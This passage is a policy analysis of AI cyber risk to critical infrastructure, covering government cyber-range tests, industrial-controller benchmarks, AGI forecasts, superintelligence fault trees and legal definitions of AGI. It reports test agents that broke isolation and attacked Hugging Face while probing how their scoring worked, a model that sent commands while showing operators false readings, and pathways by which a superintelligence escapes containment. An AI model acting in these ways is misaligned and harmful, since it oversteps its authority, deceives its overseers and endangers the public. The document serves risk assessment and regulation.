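The best public tests come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates advanced AI. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for AI agents to attack without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) covers a model made by Anthropic, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports results for a newer version of that model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (December 2026) describes a much harder test of OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical for cyberattack.

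| Range | What it simulates | Successful attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network of about 20 machines; AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert 20 hours | 6 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | Nobody defending |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | 3 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | Nobody defending |
| Zero Energy | A hardened network at a research company, with no deliberately planted way in | 11 of 11 completed runs (GPT-6 Astra) and 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra), December 2026 | Automated protection, nobody defending |

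Cooling Tower matters most for infrastructure because it includes operational technology. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it because the model got stuck on the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI warned at the time that the failure didn't prove the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Operators reassured by the April result would have been relying on the difficulty of the office network. The newer version completed the attack within weeks.

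Zero Energy has no industrial equipment, but it is better evidence of speed and scale. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, possibly for a faster run.) AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Attackers with an unrestricted copy of the model could pay for a thousand runs like these with $168,000 and investigate many more targets before choosing one.

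AISI had turned off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse. Few criminals could get copies of these models without safeguards today, but that may change. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the most advanced ones at cyberattacks. People can often remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. AISI doesn't claim that downloadable models will catch up with Astra as quickly.

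AISI gave the agents their goals, so results from the three ranges are not evidence that AI has aims of its own. The ranges also don't test recovery, because a run ends when the agent reaches its target and no engineer tries to restore the network while the agent interferes.

The results also don't measure how well the models would do against people watching for them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or could get past a capable security team. He also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A large power company with staff watching its network around the clock might have hours to notice and stop an attack like the one on Zero Energy. A small water utility with nobody on duty at night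 is much closer to the test conditions, so the results probably apply best to the operators who can least afford better defences.

There is less evidence on actively defended networks, and most of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested several models, without supporting software, against a defended company network, and only Claude Mythos reached the end of the test, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that the firm's automated defender cut AI attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. If those figures are roughly right, defence can work, but the range is too wide to use in an assessment.

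### From the network to the pump

Attackers are already reaching plants' controllers, but an attacker who does so may still not know how to damage the plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes attacks by a group that US agencies believe has links to Iran. The group has targeted controllers at American government, water and energy sites since at least March 2026. The article also reports a warning from the security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are asking public AI models about their engineering problems, and that attackers will eventually benefit from that knowledge.

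*PLCBench* (2026) tests this last step by giving AI agents access to programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps, and measuring how often the agents cause a lasting physical effect. The tests covered five models, four commercial controllers and four industrial processes. The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31%), including at least one run with every combination of controller and process.

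Among the agents that managed to change something on a controller, 44% went on to reach their goal. When the researchers let agents see more of what the process was doing, the figure rose to 64%. Not understanding the process still makes an attack harder, but less so when information about the process is easy to get. A utility could respond by limiting who can see its plant data, however general the attacker's AI is.

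Booz Allen ran a more elaborate test on an isolated imitation of a factory, with hundreds of devices and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models met all eight of the firm's objectives, the last of which was to take control of the arm and move it. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to the part that controls machinery in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and other protections slowed the models, but the models often found another way. They needed a person's approval before anything physical happened. Booz Allen both designed and judged the test.

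The models mostly did things that a skilled engineer could have done, but in far less time and with fewer specialists. For a plant that can spot an intruder in ten minutes, this changes only the size of the risk. If a plant's plans assume that staff will have a day to notice an intruder, the same speed makes those plans wrong.

In the factory test, a model found that it could send commands to the equipment while showing the operators false information. That could delay recovery. In the earlier chlorine example, the technician stepped in only because an alarm went off. If his screen and alarms had shown a normal dose, the mistake could have continued for hours. Human attackers have done this too. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while operators saw normal readings. An assessor should already have a recovery plan that works when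 the screens are wrong.

Outside the laboratory, nobody has publicly blamed an AI for physical damage to infrastructure. In the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days, but no public account attributes those attacks to AI. In May, the security firm Dragos reported that an attacker had used commercial AI to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI, directed by a person, identified a water-sector system as a possible route to industrial equipment, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

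### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI agents choosing a target by themselves comes from July 2026. While OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber abilities, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

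METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Nobody had told them to attack a real company to find out. Hugging Face could have prepared for thieves, spies and vandals without considering that test agents might attack it for this reason. Past attacks by humans would have been a poor guide to this threat, which supports the argument about aims.

Still, the agents' aim came from the task OpenAI had given them, not from a long-term goal of their own, and METR's explanation doesn't require them to have wanted power or survival. People could also see the danger without deciding whether the agents were AGIs. The case is good evidence for a register entry covering AI that acts without authorisation, but weak evidence for an entry limited to AGI and more capable systems.

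The attack also shows scale, though against a technology company rather than a power grid. It doesn't show loss of recovery, because OpenAI could move to contain the agents once it knew they were responsible. But the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI only concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. In RAND's exercises, officials also waited a week to learn that their attacker was an AI. If the target were a water supply, a week would be a long time not to know whom to contact.

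In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. This is another sign that agents can reach outside systems their developer didn't mean them to touch, but probing a website is much less serious than breaking into it, and a public website is very different from a plant's controls.

### Attacks that aren't on anyone's list

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, completed attacks on both an office network and an industrial one. This gives some support to the claim that one general system could cause failures in several sectors. No public test has yet had an AI attack several sectors at once, so nobody knows how often an AI that succeeded in one would also succeed in the others.

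A more worrying possibility is that an AI would find attacks that assessors hadn't thought of. Brown and Cox's fallback works against an attacker with unknown aims, but only if the defender can list what the attacker might do. A superintelligence that regularly found attacks that no engineer had imagined would defeat both this method and the approach based on function and access.

Zero Energy gives a small hint of this. AISI built it with a specialist security company, and the NCSC helped review its design. Even so, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that they made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than anyone had intended. This is a reason to discount the models' success, since they had an easier start than planned. But real networks contain mistakes too, and here experts had spent months on a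 small network without noticing one that an AI could use. A good human tester might have found it as well. To show that more general AI causes a different kind of risk, AISI would have to give skilled people the same network and the same time, and see whether the AI found ways in that they didn't.

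## Can the risk be estimated well enough to guide decisions?

US agencies' handling of the AI that infrastructure operators already use is worth examining before anyone scores AGI for a risk register.

### Scoring the AI already in use

By January 2024, nine US agencies had sent DHS the first 17 sector assessments. GAO checked them against six steps it considers basic.

| Step | How many assessments did it |
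|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| List uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify risks, including threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Combine likelihood and impact into a level of risk | None fully |
| List safeguards | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match safeguards to risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Only one of the 17 assessments estimated how likely any harm was. Sixteen assessments listed safeguards, but none fully matched them to the risks, partly because the agencies hadn't worked out how large each risk was.

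The agencies told GAO that they'd had only 90 days, that uses of AI kept changing and that they had little data. CISA officials thought the shortage of data might continue. But most agencies had followed a DHS template that left out likelihood, so the audit doesn't prove that estimating likelihood was impossible. A revised template from August 2024 filled most of the gaps but didn't fully address likelihood.

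DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to fix this and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025. Ten days before that date, an executive order started a review of federal infrastructure policy, and DHS says no sector assessments can go ahead until the review ends. In July 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with an expected completion date of 31 March 2027. The guidance, which concerns AI that operators already use, would then be two years late, so the same process is unlikely to produce a numerical risk estimate for AGI soon.

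### When AGI might arrive

To score the risk from AGI, an assessor would first have to estimate how likely AGI is to exist within the planning period. Forecasts from 2026 differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters were answering different questions.

Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, listed two relevant AGI questions in July 2026. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

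| Forecasters | What would count | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes several tests, including a Turing test, a school maths exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Harder tests, including a longer Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
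| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

A system could pass Metaculus's harder tests and still fail the institute's definition because it was a mediocre lawyer. Another could be an excellent lawyer, accountant and programmer but fail Metaculus's harder tests because it couldn't assemble a model car.

An infrastructure assessment that began in 2026 and looked ten years ahead would end in 2036. Both Metaculus dates fall inside that period and both of the institute's fall outside it. But a median of 2050 doesn't mean that AGI can't come sooner. The institute's experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, and if it does come, they think it is as likely to arrive before 2050 as after. That makes roughly:

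80% × 50% = 40% by 2050

Spread evenly over the 24 years from 2026, this probability would be about 17% by 2036. The experts didn't give that figure, and progress is unlikely to be so even. Still, even a third of that probability would be too high to leave the risk out on grounds of timing alone. RAND judged in 2024 that AI would very likely still be narrow in 2034, which is compatible with the institute's forecast but hard to reconcile with Metaculus's.

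In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

For infrastructure, the bigger problem with all these dates is that an AI could attack a power grid without meeting any of the definitions. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in May 2026, a month before the institute published its experts' median date of 2050. A utility that waited for AGI before raising its estimate of the likelihood of a successful attack could raise it too late.

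### A fault tree for superintelligence

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants often can't count past accidents either, because there have been so few. They use a fault tree, which starts with the accident at the top and works down through the failures that could cause it. Some failures cause trouble only in combination. If a pump stops only when the mains supply and the backup generator both fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing independently, the chance of a stop is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Engineers call this an AND gate. If the pump stops when either its motor or its controller fails, the two are joined by an OR gate, and the chance is:

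1 − (90% × 90%) = 19%

Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a tree of this kind for superintelligence in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. The catastrophe at the top happens only if a superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a global disaster. Each of these two events has three conditions below it.

For the superintelligence to gain power:

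- An AI must be able to reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself.
- Someone must build the "seed" AI that starts the process.
- Attempts to contain it must fail.

For it to cause a disaster:

- People must fail to give it safe goals.
- It must not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing must deter it.

An AND gate joins all six, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. OR gates are more common further down, because some conditions can come about in several ways. A seed AI, for example, might be an AGI, a digital copy of a human brain, or a specialist that is worse than people at most tasks but unusually good at AI research. A risk register that used the arrival of AGI as its warning of superintelligence would provide no warning if the seed AI were a specialist.

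At two points in the tree, Barrett and Baum couldn't tell which kind of gate to use, so they wrote "AND/OR?". One of these covers four safety measures that developers might build into a seed AI before launch, such as giving it safe goals and making sure that those goals stay the same as it improves. If any one measure is enough, all four have to fail before people are in danger. If all four are necessary, a single failure is enough. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others:

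Any one is enough: 50% × 50% × 50% × 50% ≈ 6%

All four are necessary: 1 − (50% × 50% × 50% × 50%) ≈ 94%

The estimates for the individual measures are the same in both cases, so better estimates wouldn't show which case applies. That would require knowing how the measures work together. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each possible gate.

"And" and "or" gates are easy to mix up. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail "or" if the finished superintelligence escapes, but then restate the condition with "and". If each failure has an independent 50% chance, the chance that containment fails is 75% with "or" and 25% with "and". "And" makes more sense, because an AI that never improved itself would never become a superintelligence.

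They left the tree without numbers because many of the probabilities were highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have taken far more research than fits in one paper. But they call quantification an important task for later work, and they see superintelligence as broadly similar to other technological dangers, which engineers already analyse in this way.

The top event in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, an AI taking control from humanity, is also the wrong one for an infrastructure assessor. If an AI blacked out one country for a month and engineers then shut it down, that wouldn't count as a catastrophe in their model. An assessor would need to draw a new tree with the blackout at the top.

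### A range of 900 to one

A reduced version of the tree shows what happens when people do fill in the numbers. The figures here are purely illustrative. Say that a catastrophe needs three steps: someone builds a superintelligence within ten years, people fail to contain it, and it then does enormous harm. One assessor is sceptical about all three steps and another is worried about all three:

Sceptical: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000

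Worried: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225, or more than one in five

The second answer is 900 times the first, although the assessors never differ by more than a factor of ten on any single step. Adding detail can widen the gap, because the assessors may disagree on each extra step.

Averaging the two answers doesn't help much, because an agency could defend either of two methods that give very different results. The ordinary average is about 11%, which is half the worried assessor's figure and barely depends on the sceptic's. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same way at any size, is about 0.75%.

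Multiplying the figures for each step is correct only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. A superintelligence with dangerous goals would probably try harder to escape than a harmless one, so failed containment is evidence of dangerous goals. An assessor who estimated the chance of dangerous goals without allowing for this would underestimate the risk.

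Some decisions are the same at both ends of the range. Suppose the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage to a country's infrastructure, a figure that is far too low if most people die but keeps the arithmetic simple. The expected loss over ten years is $250 million for the sceptic and $225 billion for the worried assessor. A precaution that reduced the risk by a tenth would be worth $25 million to the sceptic and $22.5 billion to the worried assessor. Both should buy it at $10 million and neither should at $50 billion, but they would disagree at $5 billion.

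At least they would know what they were disagreeing about. The $5 billion precaution is worth its price if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%:

5% × $1 trillion × 10% = $5 billion

The assessors now only have to agree on whether the risk is above or below 5%. This is still hard, but much easier than agreeing on a number between 0.025% and 22.5%.

The case for other precautions doesn't depend on the range. If a water utility spends $1 million a year on practising manual operation, and this cuts its $10 million expected annual loss from ordinary attacks by a fifth, the $2 million reduction justifies the spending even without counting any protection against superintelligence.

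The range is too wide to use for ranking. In the earlier illustration of a national register, an AI attack on water, power and payments had an expected loss of $50 million a year. The sceptic's estimate of $25 million a year would rank superintelligence below that attack, while the other assessor's estimate of $22.5 billion a year would rank it far above. Ranking is a main purpose of a risk register, so this seriously weakens the case for a separate entry with an ordinary score.

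### What 272 experts thought

An agency that doesn't trust two assessors can survey hundreds of experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

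For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

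| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, whatever the cause of the harm | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI concentrating power in a few hands | 18% | 11% |
| AI with the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

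The experts also rated 14 sectors of the economy and judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable across the risks as a whole. They rated health care highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and over-reliance on AI, and agriculture and manufacturing less vulnerable. The ratings don't show how a failure would spread between sectors. For example, a bank might be more exposed to AI-driven fraud than a power company, but it can't work without electricity.

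The percentages are less precise than they look. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% range of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but this range shows only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not where the true chance probably lies. The experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks that have no historical record, such as misaligned AI.

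The panel may also have been unusually worried. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they estimated only the risks in their own areas. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters did. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although part of the difference from the panel's estimates comes from a stricter definition of catastrophe, which in one tournament required 800 million deaths.

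A power or water company couldn't use any of these figures as an entry in its risk register. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers every country, every sector and several kinds of disaster, including some that wouldn't affect a water plant. On the scale used, "severe" losses also end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, so an attack on water, power and payments that cost $50 billion would fit neither category.

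The survey is more useful for deciding who should act. The experts put most of the responsibility on governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and thought users and the public were most vulnerable. That supports the earlier argument that a national body, rather than each operator, should assess the most extreme risks.

### Writing the disaster first

When an expert gives a 21% chance of catastrophe, nobody else knows exactly which catastrophe the expert had in mind. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose describing the disaster in writing before estimating its probability. They think the main difficulty with advanced AI is that analysts can't yet list what might go wrong, so they have nothing to assign probabilities to.

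Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeating cycle. One team writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently of that team, then estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Officials or company leaders combine the results and use them to inform decisions, and the cycle begins again.

Their model for the money comes from insurance. If N disasters happen in some period, and the first costs Z₁, the second Z₂ and so on, then:

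total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Both the number of disasters and the cost of each are uncertain. The water utility's average cost is still $10 million a year, but the model can also give the probabilities of higher or lower costs, such as the chance of a decade with two successful attacks and a $1 billion bill.

An analyst who used only past events would in effect assign zero risk to any disaster that had never happened. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under their assumptions, writing and pricing scenarios gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on history. They also expect the method to restrain exaggerated fears, because writing down every step can show that a vague fear is implausible. The mathematical result applies to a model, and nobody has yet compared the method's estimates with real AI disasters.

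The proposal draws on US terrorism insurance. In 2024, the government gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind. Insurers had to estimate their losses, but not the likelihood of the attack. The precedent therefore supports the easier half of the proposal, which is estimating the cost of an outage. Underwriters can work that out from buildings, customers and wages, but they have no claims record to show how often an AI will cause an outage.

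Detailed scenarios can also mislead. Adding details often makes a scenario more convincing, but each detail makes that exact event less likely. The chance of a bomb on a particular corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. An underwriter therefore has to price all similar events, and two underwriters may disagree widely about which events count as similar.

### The benchmark solar storm

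Regulators of the North American power grid plan for solar storms, another rare disaster, without asking each company how likely one is. A solar storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives electric currents through long power lines and into transformers. These currents can overheat the transformers and make the voltage collapse over a wide area, as happened in Quebec in March 1989.

Nobody knows how often the worst geomagnetic storms come, because good measurements go back only to the 1980s. By one estimate, a storm like the Carrington event of 1859 happens between once in 70 years and once in 600. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces standards for the grid, chose a single storm for everyone to plan for. Its *Benchmark Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2016) defines that storm by a peak electric field of 8 volts per kilometre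 at ground level. NERC estimated that such a storm comes about once in 100 years.

NERC worked this out from 21 years of measurements in northern Europe. Its statistical models put the 100-year storm at about 3.4 to 4 volts per kilometre, but the upper ends of their likely ranges ran from under 6 to over 12. It described its choice of 8 as conservative. Planners then adjust the figure for their own location:

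local peak = 8 × latitude factor × ground factor

The field is weaker farther from the magnetic poles and stronger over rock that conducts electricity poorly. For example, a company with factors of 0.5 and 0.8 would plan for 3.2 volts per kilometre.

NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* requires the organisations that plan the high-voltage grid to calculate, at least once every five years, whether their part of it could withstand the benchmark storm. If it couldn't, they have a year to write a plan for fixing it. They must then make any changes to procedures within two years and install any new equipment within four, unless they get an extension.

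Probability matters only when the regulator chooses the size of the storm. After that, a company only has to work out whether the grid would stay up, which is an engineering question. Two planners who disagree about how often storms come will still run the same test and can reach the same answer.

The first benchmark was flawed because NERC had averaged the field over areas about 500 kilometres wide, and the peak in small areas can be two or three times as strong. The federal energy regulator told NERC to stop relying only on averages. An early NERC draft (2017) put the local peak at 17 volts per kilometre, but the revised standard used 12, according to Power Magazine. NERC's *Supplemental GMD Event Description* (2017) describes the second storm, which planners now have to assess as well as the first. The experts never agreed on one figure, but companies could start work using the first benchmark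 while the regulators improved it.

### A benchmark for an attacker that can read it

A regulator could write a similar scenario for AI without deciding whether the attacker was an AGI. The attacker might log in through a vendor's connection with a stolen password, reach the pump controllers within 15 minutes, show the staff normal readings, and attack the neighbouring water companies on the same day. Each utility would have to show that it could keep supplying safe water for two weeks. The regulator could base the 15 minutes on Booz Allen's factory test, where one run took just over 16.

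However, an intelligent attacker, unlike the Sun, can adapt to NERC's standards. If a regulator published the AI scenario and every utility secured its vendor connections, the attacker would look for another way in. The regulator could use several scenarios and keep some details secret until the test. It could also leave out how the attacker got in and tell the utility to assume that an attacker already controlled its computers, so the attacker would learn less from the scenario.

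AI also changes much faster than the Sun. The 21 years of measurements were useful to NERC because the storms of the 1990s are a reasonable guide to those of the 2030s. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's industrial attack only weeks before a later version succeeded. A benchmark based on that failure would have been out of date within weeks, so a five-year cycle would be far too slow.

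Engineers can also repair the grid without interference once a solar storm has passed, whereas an AI attacker might still be active and corrupt the backups. The scenario would have to include this interference, but the regulator has little evidence about how much to include.

These problems are worst for superintelligence. A regulator can describe an attacker somewhat better than today's models by adding a margin to the test results, as NERC did when it chose 8 volts per kilometre. It can't do that for a system that would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly everything. If the scenario put no limits on the attacker, every utility would fail and learn nothing, but any limits would be guesses. The regulator could instead specify only the outage, such as a month with no networked controls, no telephones and no crews from the next county. A utility could test itself against that, but the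 regulator would still have to justify choosing a month, and it wouldn't have 21 years of measurements to draw on, as NERC did.

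## Can a regulator say which systems belong in each category?

A regulator can tell water companies to prepare for a two-week outage without deciding what kind of AI might cause it. A law that bans superintelligence or requires a licence to build AGI is harder to write, because an official has to decide whether the law applies to a particular model.

### What a legal definition has to do

*Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) lists the requirements for a legal definition. The definition should cover only what the law aims to control. People should be able to tell whether a given case falls under it without expertise or much work. It should also stay usable as the technology changes.

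Schuett thinks that definitions of "artificial intelligence" fail these tests. He thinks lawmakers should drop the term and instead name whatever creates the risk, such as a technical method like reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), a use like facial recognition, or an ability like moving physical objects. His tests apply just as well to AGI and superintelligence, although he was writing about AI in general.

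Making a category easy to apply can conflict with making it cover the dangerous systems. A law covering every model whose name begins with a vowel would be easy to apply but would have nothing to do with danger. If the law instead covered "any AI that could destroy the power grid", it would address the danger, but a company about to train a model couldn't know whether the law would cover it. Certainty matters most when the penalty is prison, since American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

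### Comparing AI with people

Most definitions of AGI compare a system's performance with that of humans. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades that performance on a scale. It put that year's chatbots at the lowest level of AGI, "emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles. A "superhuman" system outperforms everybody, and Morris and colleagues call this level artificial superintelligence.

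The comparison group makes a large difference to a system's rating. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against that of fluent, literate adults. A model could easily be better than most of the population at contract law and still be worse than most lawyers.

The scale also doesn't specify which tasks should count. A regulator who adopted it would have to choose perhaps several hundred tasks, measure how well skilled adults do each one, and repeat the work as developers trained models on similar tasks. Companies would likely dispute many of the regulator's choices.

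*A Definition of AGI* (2025), which Dan Hendrycks wrote with a large group of co-authors seven months after *Superintelligence Strategy* had criticised the term, does provide a test. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and his co-authors took ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence and gave each one 10% of the total score:

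- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- processing images
- processing sound
- speed

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored just under 60%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, because they lost what they had learned when a session ended.

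This is much more precise than "most cognitive tasks", and a regulator could at least run it. But the score wasn't designed to measure danger to infrastructure. A model with full marks for everything except sound would get 90% and fall short of AGI, but attacking a water plant's computers doesn't require hearing. Hendrycks and his co-authors have a separate term, "Cyberwarfare AI", for a system that can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Such a system need not be an AGI.

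Definitions of superintelligence differ in how far AI must surpass humans and at how many tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* requires AI to be vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes AI that can surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. A system slightly better than every human at every task would meet only MIRI's description, while one that was vastly better at everything except judging poetry would meet only the first definition. The difference hardly matters for a forecast, but a company facing prosecution would rely on it in its defense.

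Some lawmakers have avoided a fixed threshold by comparing new AI with existing AI. A US defence bill, as DefenseScoop quotes it, would create a Pentagon panel on systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. This comparison works for a planning committee, which can change its agenda after each release. It would make a poor basis for a ban, because the ban might stop covering each new system once it was released and became an existing system itself.

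### Adding autonomy

The physicist Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He says the "A" in AGI should stand for "autonomous", and in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes may be very good at its job, but it is narrow and does nothing until someone runs it. A self-driving car acts by itself but can't do much except drive. Aguirre thinks people can control systems like these, and that the serious danger begins when one system has all three qualities.

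His regulatory tiers therefore place lighter rules on a system that is strong in one or two of the qualities than on one that is strong in all three. He would also prohibit, at least for now, any system that exceeds a fixed limit on computing power. A developer could stay out of the strictest tier by building a system that was intelligent and general but took no action without a person's approval.

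For infrastructure, Aguirre's definition is better than a test score because it covers autonomy. The attacker in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises was dangerous because it acted without anyone directing it. A utility can also check whether a product acts by itself.

But "high" has no numerical threshold, and autonomy isn't a fixed property of a model. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent without changing the model, by adding a web browser and a short loop of code that repeatedly prompts it for the next step. A developer could therefore sell a model as a passive assistant, and a customer could make it autonomous the same day.

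Requiring all three qualities would also exclude a system that knew only about industrial controllers and searched for them by itself, because it would be too narrow to be an AGI. Aguirre would still regulate it in a lower tier, but a law that copied only his definition of AGI wouldn't cover it.

### Counting the computation

Legislators who want a number have mostly chosen the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model, counted in basic arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

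training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just below 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the threshold.

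A company can do this calculation before it trains a system, and an inspector can check the result against the company's chip and electricity records. A developer can't use any of the other definitions to work out in advance which category its system will fall into, so the computing test is much more precise and practicable.

It does much worse at tracking the danger. OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4, but the research organisation Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

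6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on many tests of mathematics and programming, though it was trained with about a sixth of the computation. A threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations would have covered GPT-4 but not V3.

Lowering the line every year would help. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate it would halve three times in two years, so a regulator who wanted to keep catching the same ability would have to cut 10²⁵ to:

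10²⁵ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁴

As chips get cheaper, more universities and small firms would be able to afford that much computation. The regulator would then have to either oversee a growing number of developers or leave abilities that once caused alarm unexamined. The count also leaves out the computation a model uses after training, although some models do much better on hard problems when given more time.

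*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using training compute only as a first filter. It would identify the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models would determine what happens next. The EU's AI Act comes close to this. A developer whose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risks if its capabilities justify it.

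### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

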